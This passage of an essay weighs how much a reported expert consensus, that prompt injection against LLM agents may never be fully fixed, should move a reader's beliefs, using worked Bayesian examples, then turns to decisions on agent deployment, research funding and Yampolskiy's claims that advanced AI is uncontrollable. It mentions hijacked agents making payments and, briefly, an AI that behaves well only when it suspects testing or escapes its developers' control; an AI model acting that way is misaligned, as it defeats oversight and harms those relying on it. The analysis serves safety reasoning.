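Dellsén assumes that each of the 49 experts, judging independently, would accept the theory 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. All 49 would then accept a true theory only about 0.6 per cent of the time, while exactly 44 would accept it about 18 per cent of the time. In his example with 100 experts, even a 1 per cent chance of groupthink makes it a serious rival explanation when all of them agree. Agreement among 95 of the 100 is the strongest evidence for the theory, and unanimous agreement is only about as strong as agreement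 among 86.

*When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, another paper by Dellsén, argues that disagreement about other questions also gives outsiders a reason to trust what a field agrees on. This supports the Dagstuhl claim a little, because the group that discussed the use of LLMs in peer review recorded several disagreements. The participants evidently felt able to contradict one another.

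### When you can follow the argument

People who can assess the evidence themselves are in a different position. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains why with a lawn sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 90 per cent, whether or not you also know that it is night. If you know only that it is night, the chance is 9 per cent. Night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler, so knowing that the sprinkler is on "screens off" the night.

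In theory, expert opinion works the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts believe the claims because they have heard the arguments. If you know only that the experts believe something, you can infer that there is probably a good argument for it. If you already have the argument and can judge it, you don't need that inference:

P(true | argument, experts believe it) = P(true | argument).

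The two sides are exactly equal only if you know everything that persuaded the experts and can judge it as well as they can. Yudkowsky accepted that good authorities are more likely to know of any counter-evidence, and that judging a single step of an argument may take thirty years of experience. He warned against applying the idea to global warming, because there is too much evidence for an amateur to check. One reader objected that experts seldom give a full technical case, and that the arguments they present are often only a small part of what convinced them.

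Part of the case for the Dagstuhl claim is an argument about mixing instructions with data, which a programmer can check in ten minutes. Hearing that forty experts accept that argument adds little. The experts could still add something they haven't published, such as a list of defences they tried and gave up on.

No comparable argument shows that what is true of today's models will always be true. Readers have only the experts' authority to rely on for that part of the claim, and that authority is weakest here because earlier forecasts of this kind have a mixed record.

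### An illustrative update

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much weight a consensus claim still deserves given these problems. The hypothesis is that by the end of 2036, nobody will have a complete fix for general-purpose agents, meaning agents that can read anything and act on what they read. A fix counts as complete if such an agent has passed a hacking contest like the $1 million one proposed earlier. This is a weaker claim than "always", so anyone who accepts the Dagstuhl sentence should accept it too.

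Suppose that before hearing about the seminar you think the hypothesis is 70 per cent likely. Your odds are 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. To update, you multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. Suppose an expert would endorse the hypothesis 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 50 per cent of the time if it were false. Each endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6.

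If the forty experts were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.6⁴⁰, or about 146 million. You would then have to put the chance of a fix at about one in 340 million, which is more certainty than any group's predictions about future technology can justify.

With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, forty experts are worth only about 3.1 independent ones (3.15 before rounding). The combined ratio is then

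1.6^3.15 ≈ 4.4,

which raises the odds to about 10 to 1 and your belief to 91 per cent.

But you didn't see forty experts agree. You read a report that they had. A ratio of 4.4 would result, for instance, if the chance of a real consensus were 66 per cent when the hypothesis is true and 15 per cent when it is false. Suppose that someone always reports a real consensus, and that when there isn't one, someone reports it anyway half the time. Then

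P(report | true) = 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.83,

P(report | false) = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575.

The ratio falls to 0.83 / 0.575, or about 1.4, and your belief rises only from 70 to 77 per cent.

Half may be too harsh on Van hamme, who was in the room. If you use the earlier figures for a writer who has a product to sell (90 per cent if there was a consensus and 30 per cent if there wasn't), you end at 81 per cent.

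### Which numbers matter

The next table changes one input at a time. The chance of a real consensus if the hypothesis is true stays at 66 per cent.

| Input | Value used above | Belief with a lower value | Belief with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 70% | 59% (if 50%) | 93% (if 90%) |
| Chance of a report when there is no consensus | 50% | 87% (if 10%) | 71% (if 90%) |
| Correlation between experts' errors | 0.3 | 79% (if 0.1) | 75% (if 0.5) |
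| Likelihood ratio per expert | 1.6 | 75% (if 1.3) | 78% (if 2) |

Your starting belief matters most, followed by the chance of a false report. The quality and independence of the experts hardly matter, because the reporting step limits how much their agreement can change your mind. If a consensus would be reported half the time even when none existed, a report can at most double the odds that the problem is unfixable, however good the experts are. A starting belief of 70 per cent could then rise to 82 per cent at most.

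You can easily count the experts twice when choosing a starting belief. Tetlock's results suggest that claims like this one fail about 15 per cent of the time and so hold about 85 per cent of the time. Because that 85 per cent describes claims that experts have already endorsed, it is a rough alternative to the whole calculation, not a starting belief. Similarly, if you reached 70 per cent by studying the argument about instructions and data yourself, an expert who accepts the same argument gives you less new evidence. If that lowered the ratio per expert to 1.1, the report would raise your belief only to 72 per cent.

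You can account for later evidence in the same way. Suppose you think the improvements that testers measured in 2026 were 1.5 times as likely if a complete fix is less than ten years away as if it isn't. Your belief then falls from 77 to 69 per cent, which cancels the effect of the consensus report.

A published private poll would have been worth much more than the report. Suppose the organisers had asked all forty participants about this hypothesis and had promised beforehand to publish the numbers whatever they were. Readers would no longer have to worry about a consensus that didn't exist. They could also count the dissenters, each of whom has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. If the answers still count as 3.15 independent ones, in the same proportions, the results are:

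| Participants who endorse the hypothesis | Belief after the poll |
|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | 91% |
| 33 of 40 | 83% |
| 26 of 40 | 69% |
| 20 of 40 | 54% |

A majority of 26 to 14 would barely change your confidence in the hypothesis. In this example, half the experts would endorse the hypothesis even if it were false, so a modest majority is about as likely whether it is true or false. The figure for 40 out of 40 is probably too high, because the calculation leaves out the groupthink that Dellsén warns about.

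### Deploying an agent and funding research

How much the difference between 77 and 91 per cent matters depends on what you have to decide. A company that wants an agent to read its email and make payments needs to know whether someone could hijack that agent this year, not what researchers will have achieved by 2036. Testers have broken into recent models even with safeguards on.

Suppose a hijacked agent could cost the company $500,000. Having an employee approve every payment would prevent the loss and cost $20,000 a year. Requiring approval is worthwhile if the chance of a successful attack is above 4 per cent a year ($20,000 / $500,000). Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent should both require approval. The company should therefore design its system as if injection will sometimes succeed, even if its engineers are optimistic about a fix.

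A research funder has to be more careful with the probability. Imagine a $20 million programme to build a model that keeps instructions and data apart. A complete fix within ten years would be worth $10 billion to the world. If there is going to be one, there is a 2 per cent chance that it will depend on this programme. The expected value is

(chance of a fix) × 0.02 × $10 billion = (chance of a fix) × $200 million,

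so the programme is worth funding if the chance of a fix is above 10 per cent.

If the probability that the problem is unfixable is 77 per cent, the chance of a fix is 23 per cent and the programme is worth $46 million. At 91 per cent, the programme is worth only about $18 million, which is less than it costs. A funder who treated the forty experts as independent would value it at about 60 cents. Correcting for correlation and reporting reverses the funder's decision but doesn't change the company's.

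This calculation gives no value to a partial fix, which is too pessimistic after a year in which better training made attacks much rarer. If the programme also had an even chance of producing a partial defence worth $50 million, that chance alone would be worth $25 million, enough to cover the cost even at 91 per cent.

A researcher can work on such a programme without expecting it to succeed. Lewis distinguishes between what you believe by your own lights and what you believe all things considered, which takes account of other people's views. You might find your approach convincing, accept most experts' view that it will probably fail, and pursue it anyway, because a field is more likely to find an answer when many people try different things.

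He adds that you should usually report the first kind of belief to others, so that they can combine it with other people's without counting anyone's view twice.

### Two ways of being wrong

If people wrongly believe that a problem can't be solved, they may stop looking for a solution. Miller describes how this can happen even without a claim of impossibility. In 1954 a prominent scientist published a paper that seemed to refute the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. For about thirty years, medical scientists agreed that the cause was excess acid. Patients took antacids for what seemed to be a chronic illness, although a single course of antibiotics could have cured many of them. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself to make his colleagues take the theory seriously. In 2005 he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize for their work.

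The opposite mistake is to believe in a fix that isn't coming. Companies might give their agents access to everything and wait for a patch, while researchers spend years on defences that attackers will break. The damage could be severe, but people would notice the missing money and leaked private data, whereas nobody notices a discovery that didn't happen because the researchers went into another field. That difference is a reason to keep funding some work on a complete fix even when most experts are pessimistic.

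A funder who hears that a problem is unfixable should ask which approach the experts have in mind before cutting the budget for every kind of defence. The funder need not support them all equally, and could move money from another filter to designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do. Pessimism about the present design may have been useful if it pushed people toward systems such as CaMeL.

### Claims that alignment is unsolvable

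Some people make a similar claim about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that people will never be able to fully control an AI much more intelligent than themselves. He draws on impossibility results from several fields, including Turing's work on programs that may never stop. He also thinks those who say control is possible should bear the burden of proof.

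In one of his arguments, he imagines giving a perfectly obedient AI the order "Disobey!" Obeying this order means disobeying it, and vice versa, so no system can obey every possible order. This is true, but it rules out only a kind of control that nobody needs, just as the theorem about perfect filters doesn't rule out very good ones.

Critics make a similar reply to Yampolskiy's use of Turing's result. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it multiplies numbers correctly, yet engineers make chips that multiply correctly. They only have to find one design they can check, not judge every possible design. Yampolskiy reasonably answers that developers train today's AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and that nobody understands the result well enough to check it as an engineer checks a chip. That makes his claim more convincing for today's systems than for all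 possible ones.

Yampolskiy's view that advanced AI can't be controlled has no expert consensus behind it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The question wasn't whether alignment is solvable, and some respondents may have doubted that anyone will build such powerful systems. But the answers would be surprising if most of the field thought control was impossible. Yampolskiy has published his arguments at length, so a reader who can assess them should do that and give little extra weight to his belief in them.

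An imperfect solution is more useful against prompt injection than against losing control of an advanced AI system. A bank can survive an occasional successful attack, repair the damage and improve its defences. If an AI system more capable than its developers escaped their control, they might not get a second chance, so a problem whose solution is "never complete" could be nearly as bad as one that is impossible to solve. Testing is also harder, because a capable system might behave well only while it suspects someone is testing it.

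Because of these differences, a developer of such a system should require a much lower probability of failure before deploying it than a company would for an email assistant. For a research funder, even a small chance of solving alignment could justify a large budget, because a solution would be so valuable if someone builds these systems anyway. Even if Yampolskiy is right that the chance is small, it would still make sense to fund the research and hold off on building the system.
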